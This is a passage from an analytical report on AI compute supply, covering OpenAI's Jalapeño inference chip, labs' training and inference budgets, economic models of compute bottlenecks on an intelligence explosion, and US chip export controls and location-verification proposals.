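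### What an inference chip frees up

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run models, not to pretrain them, but the chip can still give OpenAI more compute for training. When Jalapeño serves users, the GPUs that would otherwise serve them can be used for R&D.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts, with roughly 0.95 each for R&D and inference. If OpenAI had then received enough Jalapeños to replace 0.5 gigawatts of the GPUs serving users, it could have moved those GPUs to R&D, increasing R&D compute by about half, to 1.45 gigawatts. If users had meanwhile wanted 0.5 gigawatts more inference, the new chips would have served them and R&D would have gained nothing directly. But without the chips, OpenAI would have had to turn users away or take GPUs from its researchers.

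Some of the freed GPUs may not suit a large pretraining run, which needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them. GPUs that used to serve users may sit in smaller groups at several sites, though they are still fine for most experiments.

Inference chips can also do some R&D work directly. In RL, the model must generate many answers, which is inference, before training can reinforce the good ones. Generating synthetic data and running AI agents that help with research are also inference. As labs do more of this work, the distinction between training chips and inference chips matters less.

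Jalapeño will provide a modest share of OpenAI's capacity at first. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 are more than OpenAI used for all its inference in 2025. But OpenAI has roughly tripled its power capacity each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At that pace it would have 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and Jalapeño would account for about 8%. If OpenAI only doubled its capacity each year, Jalapeño would account for about 17%.

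### When a lab runs short

Anthropic is the clearest public case of a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's server capacity wasn't keeping up with demand, and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Buying too much hurts their margins, and buying too little loses customers to competitors.

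In 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.67 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference compute. At that rate, if it had been $100 million short of inference compute while customers were waiting, it would have lost roughly $167 million in revenue and $67 million in gross profit, plus whatever the customers who left would have spent later.

Anthropic was limiting customers' usage in the same half-year that most of its compute spending went to R&D. Moving a tenth of the R&D compute to inference would have raised its serving capacity by at least 15%. Some of the research chips may have been unsuitable for inference or in the wrong place, but Anthropic probably also thought the research was worth more than the extra sales. A usage cap therefore shows that a lab has less total compute than it wants, but not that its training has stalled.

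Release delays caused by chip shortages are much harder to document. Labs seldom announce release dates far ahead, and a lab that starts a training run late has little reason to publish its original plan. Experiments that nobody ran leave even less evidence. The public record is therefore biased towards shortages that customers notice, and a lab could lose months of research without any outsider knowing.

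Anthropic has since bought a lot more compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. It even rents capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it.

### How much compute a frontier model takes

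Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

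The cost formula shows how small such a run is for a company of Anthropic's size. An Nvidia H100 has a peak rate of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. With 25% utilisation and a price of $2.25 per GPU-hour, both near the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges, 10^26 operations take

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 112 million GPU-hours

and cost about $250 million. RL uses chips less efficiently, so a run that averages 10% utilisation would cost about $630 million. That is 3–7% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. If they could all have worked on the run at 25% utilisation, they would have finished it in about four days. The estimate is crude, especially as Anthropic also trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, but no plausible correction would turn a run like this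 into the main use of its compute.

Anthropic could therefore have trained much larger models than most of the ones it released. It may have had trouble finding enough chips in one place. A larger model also costs more to serve, because the chips have to read more weights for each token. A shortage of inference compute can limit model size even when a lab has plenty of compute for training, since a lab that is already rationing its customers' usage has a strong reason to keep its models small.

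Kaplan wrote only that "most" models were below 10^26, so a few could be much larger. In a reply to backslashN, another forum user guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more than that. Kaplan's statement also covers only models that Anthropic released. Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2.

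### What Anthropic and Google credit for their progress

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same compute, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In the same article, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims fit the spending figures, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and if those experiments work, the final training run can stay small.

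Even with full access to the data, dividing the credit between algorithms and compute is hard because Anthropic's research spending grew as its algorithms improved. Kaplan can know exactly how many operations each Claude model used. But to work out how much the algorithms contributed, Anthropic has to estimate how much compute its old methods would have needed to match a new model, because nobody pays to train a model that way. To find out how much algorithmic progress it would have made with a tenth of the experiments, it would have to rerun several years of research.

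"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, or nearly 1.9 times each year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26, so the proportions could be quite different at a frontier lab. But labs now use a lot of chips to generate and filter data, so the result suggests that compute matters more to "algorithmic" progress than the name implies.

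In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google also reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress overall, although AI wrote most of its production code.

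Kaplan was explaining several years of progress, while Google was explaining why one model performed above its trend. Both could be right, because algorithms could produce most of the trend and extra compute could still explain a jump above it. Google can know that Argon got more compute, but outsiders can't check how much of the jump this caused. The other factor Google cited, "organisational investment", could cover almost anything, and the index is Google's own.

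Each explanation also serves the interests of the company giving it. Google designs its own chips and owns an enormous number of data centres, so it benefits if customers and investors believe that compute matters most. Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it benefits if they believe that clever methods matter more. The 10^26 figure is more trustworthy than either explanation because it is specific and Anthropic's staff and auditors could contradict it.

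### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's disclosure came with more data. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. They measure how well each model predicts text before RL. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. This is the same quantity as pretraining loss.

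The independent evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of compute and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

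METR doesn't sell chips or AI models, so its calculation is more neutral than a lab's account of its own success. But OpenAI chose the models and the test text, which comes from its own codebase. The calculation covers only 13 models, and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for each. METR can therefore show that loss fell faster, but not whether more compute or better algorithms caused this.

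An ordinary explanation is that OpenAI managed to scale up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and took advantage of compute it had been unable to use well. The forum post doesn't prove this, but the explanation fits the data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older GPT-4.5. Some of the steep fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached by training an unusually large model.

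If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining progress before 2026 was not mainly limited by the number of chips it had. More chips would have helped with experiments and RL, but a bigger pretraining run might have failed. Once the pretraining method worked, the amount of compute mattered again.

Measurement problems may also be part of the explanation. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When text is divided into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so scores per token aren't comparable without a correction. This change could distort the old trend, but it came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the recent drop.

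A faster fall in loss doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan stresses that loss leaves out whatever a model learns from RL. Two broader capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. METR has suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, which a next-token prediction test doesn't capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

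The indices did show accelerations earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's pace of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just scaled up RL a year later than OpenAI. That would mean compute contributed more to the acceleration, since large-scale RL needs a lot of it.

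### Can AI researchers replace compute?

Labs now have AI systems that can do a growing part of their research. If a lab could run thousands of good AI researchers, it might choose its experiments so well that it needed far fewer chips for them. On the other hand, the researchers might all end up waiting for the same chips. Economists describe both possibilities with one formula:

output = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

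K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and r sets how easily one can replace the other. K and L both start at 1, so output does too. The weights of 0.5 are only an example.

With r = −0.5, ten times as much labour and the same compute give

(0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−0.5)^−2 ≈ 2.3

times the output. As L grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero, and output approaches 0.5^−2 = 4. With r = 0.5, the same tenfold increase raises output 4.3 times, and there is no ceiling.

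| Research labour | Compute | Output if r = −0.5 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.8 | 266 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 29 |

The last row matters most for chip supply. If a lab with 100 times as much research labour lost half its experimental compute, it would lose almost half its output if r were −0.5, but only about 5% if r were 0.5. AI researchers could therefore make chips much more or much less important to progress, depending on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

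Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. It is related to r by

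r = (σ − 1)/σ

so r is positive when σ is above 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and the labs used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes r about 0.61. With that value in the formula above, ten times the labour would give about 4.6 times the output.

They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current models:

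experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If frontier models become ten times as large, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many of these experiments. Each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each operation became cheaper, and the estimate of σ changed completely, to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

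Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first, which uses raw compute as the input, has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. Doing so changed the estimate a lot, which seems a good reason to doubt that raw compute is the right input.

The data behind both estimates are weak. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include people who don't do research. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

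Wu's later work with Denain makes the assumption look less plausible. If final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, the rest of R&D cost nine times as much as the final runs, rather than the assumed third. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if the actual ratio stayed the same from year to year, but there is no good evidence that it did.

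### An intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI could improve itself very quickly without new hardware. Better algorithms would let a lab run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and these would find still better algorithms. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

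dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is research effort from a formula like the one above, and θ is a constant. φ determines whether proportional improvements become easier (φ > 1) or harder (φ < 1) as algorithms get better. λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

If labour can replace compute, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it can't, the fixed supply of chips caps F, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. They find a φ that high implausible because human researchers would then have set off an explosion without AI.

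Recent work describes the role of chips in more detail but doesn't settle how much they limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run AI researchers, and also considers human labour and training compute. A shortage of any of these can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. The separation matters because AI researchers run on accelerators that could be used for experiments, so a chip shortage reduces both experiment compute (K) and research labour (L).

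*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI that does more research per unit of compute and AI that can take over tasks only humans could do before. If some tasks still need people, making AI more efficient eventually stops helping much, while making it more capable removes the bottleneck. But the paper's model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so the paper can't show whether a chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion.

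Another objection is that some of the progress labs credit to algorithms wouldn't have happened without growth in compute, because some algorithms improve efficiency only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the lab reports that its algorithms are about three times as efficient. If compute had stayed at 10^25 operations, the new algorithms might have produced a model that the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times.

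Davidson thinks this correction is small in practice because labs probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. This is plausible for an explosion that lasts less than a year, but less reassuring over a long shortage. Davidson wants labs to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would be more useful than further claims about whether algorithms or compute mattered most.

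### If compute grew more slowly

A simple forecast treats capability as a result of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, the time to reach X times today's effective compute is

years = ln X ÷ (ln c + ln a)

Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so c is about 4. If a = 3, which is only a guess, and a new capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, OpenAI would reach it in about 2.8 years.

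| Case (illustrative figures) | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Years | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent compute growth continues | 4× | 3× | 2.8 | |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2× | 3× | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow with it | 2× | 1.7× | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Compute slows, AI researchers make up for it | 2× | 6× | 2.8 | 0 |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms don't slow | 1× | 3× | 6.3 | 3.5 |

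The same slowdown in compute causes a delay of nearly three years or none at all, depending on what happens to algorithms. The third row is the better guide if experiments and labour are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Their first estimate points towards the fourth row. Which row fits better may well change over time, because AI researchers could at first make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments, but later run out of useful small-scale experiments.

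Slower growth in the world's chip production wouldn't necessarily slow a frontier lab right away. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI can keep growing by outbidding others, though not for long at its recent pace. If it started with 12% and quadrupled its compute each year while the world's compute doubled, it would have 24% after one year, 48% after two and 96% after three.

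A lab can also move chips between uses. If final training runs take 10% of its R&D compute, the lab could raise that share to 40% and make the runs four times as large, an increase equal to a full year of OpenAI's recent growth. This would leave a third less compute for experiments, so the lab's algorithms might improve more slowly afterwards. The lab also couldn't quadruple the share again the next year.

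## Chip supply as a tool of AI governance

A government that can decide who gets accelerators has some control over who can build advanced AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI this way. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons:

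- Outsiders can detect it, because training and running large models takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- Sellers and governments can exclude people from it, because a chip is a physical object and a file can be copied.
- Officials can quantify it by counting chips and operations.
- A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, including design and fabrication.

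A government can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence what they build and when, and to enforce its rules.

### What custom chips change

Custom chips mostly affect the last property, and only the design part of it. OpenAI now has its own accelerator and Anthropic is hiring a team to build one, so Nvidia's customer list covers less of the market than it used to. But these designers all still need a leading foundry, HBM from one of three suppliers, and advanced packaging. Governments are therefore now better off checking chip factories than chip designers.

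Most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The rule works as long as TSMC and Taiwan's government cooperate, and so far they have.

A large data centre is equally easy to find whether it uses custom chips or GPUs. Finding a particular training run is much harder. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would take about 52,000 Nvidia H100s at 25% utilisation, which would draw about 73 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Many ordinary data centres draw that much power, and nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a model or serving users.

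Measuring custom chips is also harder. Nvidia has to publish specifications to sell its chips, but a lab that keeps its chips for itself doesn't. OpenAI chose to publish Jalapeño's specifications. For a chip without public specifications, officials would have to trust the designer or test a sample.

Nvidia's refusal to sell wouldn't stop a lab that has its own chip, so excluding that lab requires the cooperation of its foundry. A company can also get around exclusion by renting chips in another country.

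### Limits on a chip's performance

In late August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports. That October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with a general rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that the rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS defined the controlled chips by performance. Its current measure is total processing performance:

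TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia took about a month to offer Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold an H100 with slowed connections as the H800. Both chips kept the full arithmetic capacity of the originals for AI work.

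In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from buying many small, advanced chips in place of a few big ones. BIS also set lighter controls for a band of weaker chips. On the same day it tightened the equipment rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also extended those rules to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

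Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9. The lighter controls started at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600, so the H20 fell just below both thresholds. It had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity, but its memory bandwidth was 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Decode depends on memory bandwidth, so the H20 could produce answers faster than the H100, and the BIS controls therefore limited training far more than inference.

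| Chip | TPP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed until October 2023 because of slower connections |
| H20 | 2,368 | Just under the 2023 limits |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Eligible for a licence since January 2026 |
| Jalapeño | 53,600 | More than 11 times the 4,800 limit |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed an export licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and connection bandwidth. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that loosened the policy for some chips, including the H200, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI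 Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, including anyone who rents the chips remotely.

The January rule covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so this time the government seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

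Faster chip design probably wouldn't make these limits much easier to avoid. Nvidia made the A800 and H20 by slowing or disabling parts of existing designs, which takes far less time than designing a new chip. A company that started from scratch at Jalapeño's pace would need 22 months from the first RTL to deployment. The US government changed its rules for China in October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026, or every 9 to 18 months, so the rules could easily change again before a new chip was ready.

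Faster design would be more useful for working around an export limit that omitted an important aspect of chip performance and stayed in force for years. The 2023 rule, for instance, did not limit memory bandwidth, so a designer could have built a much better inference chip than the H20 under the same TPP limit.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter every year, because it falls further behind the best chips. But it loses its purpose once the restricted country can make its own chips above the limit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of more than 12,000, so refusing to sell China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 now matters only if Huawei can't make enough of its own.

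### Checks at the foundry

In 2024, processor dies that TSMC had made for another Chinese design company turned up in Huawei's accelerators. The spread of custom chips could weaken controls mainly by giving foundries more customers, and so more chances to be deceived about where a chip will end up.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a foundry due-diligence rule. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre accelerator. An approved designer can overcome this presumption by vouching for its own chip. For other designers, a trusted packaging company can do so by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, so unlike the TPP limits, it allows for growth in the transistor counts of ordinary chips.

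Transistor count is a good test because a competitive accelerator is hard to make without many transistors. AMD's MI455X has more than ten times the limit. The packager also sees whether the chip has HBM beside it, regardless of what the customer says the chip is for.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened these rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that designers without approval now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the purpose is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

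A start-up in one of these countries may now find it hard to get a legitimate chip made. This will hardly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are American companies with well-known partners.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November a Chinese lab could legally use chips that it couldn't buy. Export law covered shipping a chip to a Chinese company, wherever that company's office was. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that official guidance from May confirmed this for subsidiaries with Chinese parents. But renting time on a chip that belonged to someone else didn't count as an export. According to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.)

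The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap with a Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS closed it first, with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

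BIS set the threshold at a total TPP of 12,000,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, but still useful. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. These chips have the same arithmetic capacity as H200s, so a data centre just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months.

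A lab might try to rent 750 chips in each of ten places, so the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. But it may be hard to prove that two sites are linked, and a lab doesn't need to link them to run separate experiments or generate synthetic data, which make up a large part of AI research.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipment.

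BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts and products people see. The exemption spares a lot of business that has little to do with frontier AI, but the same accelerators can train a language model at other times. Enforcing it requires knowing what the chips are running, as well as where they are and who rents them.

One of the first effects came in the week the rule came out, when Moonshot dropped a $150 million plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 of them for a year,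 well above the threshold.

By late November the price had fallen 7%, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall may have other causes, but we would expect it if the rule freed chips for everyone else. When a lab is barred from using a chip, the chip stays on the market, and in a shortage someone else will rent it.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

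Chinese labs have good reason to say that chip export controls have slowed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anonymous sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If a lab's speed were proportional to its compute, that would mean Moonshot gets at least half of its compute abroad. If its researchers could partly make up for missing chips, the share would be higher.

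This forecast depends on Moonshot losing all access, which hasn't happened yet. Moonshot's rival Z.AI has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, but that delay is harder to interpret. One of the sources blamed it partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The delay began before the new rule took effect, so the rule can't explain much of it, though the source thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

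Other evidence suggests that the controls have limited the performance of Chinese models less than they have limited Chinese access to compute. DeepSeek V3 competed with the leading American models of its time, and it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, in the same month that GLM-5.5 was late. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Z.AI benefits from making this claim, but a lab that is short of chips also has a strong reason to find such designs.

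Chinese labs also kept getting foreign chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was taking place. The labs have made their progress so far while they could buy H20s legally, rent better chips abroad and apparently get some through smugglers, so that progress doesn't show what would happen under controls that worked.

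China's own accelerators could eventually make the controls irrelevant, but HBM is a serious obstacle. Chinese factories make Huawei's processor dies on older equipment, with lower yields than TSMC's. The United States also restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory before the rule took effect. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is developing HBM, and Huawei announced its own version in 2025.

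A million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at 128 gigabytes each, need 128 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), only about 3% of industry demand in 2026. A modest leak of HBM past export controls, or a modest Chinese HBM factory, would therefore make a big difference to Huawei. Over several years, restricting chipmaking equipment may matter more than restricting finished chips, because China can't make good HBM or advanced processors in quantity without that equipment.

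The export controls have probably left Chinese labs with much less compute and some months behind where they would otherwise be. A more precise estimate would need a comparison with Chinese labs that had free access to chips, and no such labs exist. Introl, a data-centre company, says the gap in compute between the US and China appears to have widened since the controls began. That is easier to believe than a claim about models, because the controls act directly on compute.

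### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to passing stricter export controls. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control acts. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in Blackwell's class to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act is meant to reveal where exported chips actually are. The package will probably become law, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

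A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure. Chip policy has changed direction so often that a lab planning a data centre for 2029 can't rely on today's rules. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide chip licensing, never came into force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the rule would also have controlled exports of model weights. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

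The Chip Security Act is the most relevant to chip designers. A version that Representative Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms for exported AI chips. The department could choose among on-site audits, statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and electronic location checks. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that the work would need ten more officials, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

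Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. Audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knows the audit date can return the chips beforehand. Better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but Huizenga's text has the same two-year periods.

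Huizenga's text puts the duty on companies that design chips and exempts foundries that only make them. The due-diligence rule does the opposite, which better suits a market with a growing number of designers. Huizenga's text also exempts chips in the United States, so Jalapeños in American data centres would never need the mechanism. That is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but the government would learn nothing from it about the computing power of American labs.

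### How a location check works

The usual method for checking a chip's location measures how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

distance from the server ≤ 100 × t kilometres

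A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive earlier. The chip's key has to be hard to extract, or a computer near the server could use it to answer on the chip's behalf.

Several recent generations of Nvidia chips already have protected keys, so Nvidia can add location checks through software and firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. On 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software combines server data with response times and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. AiSeek's *NVIDIA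 to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026) says these include chips already in operation. This coverage is a useful start, but Anthropic alone had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

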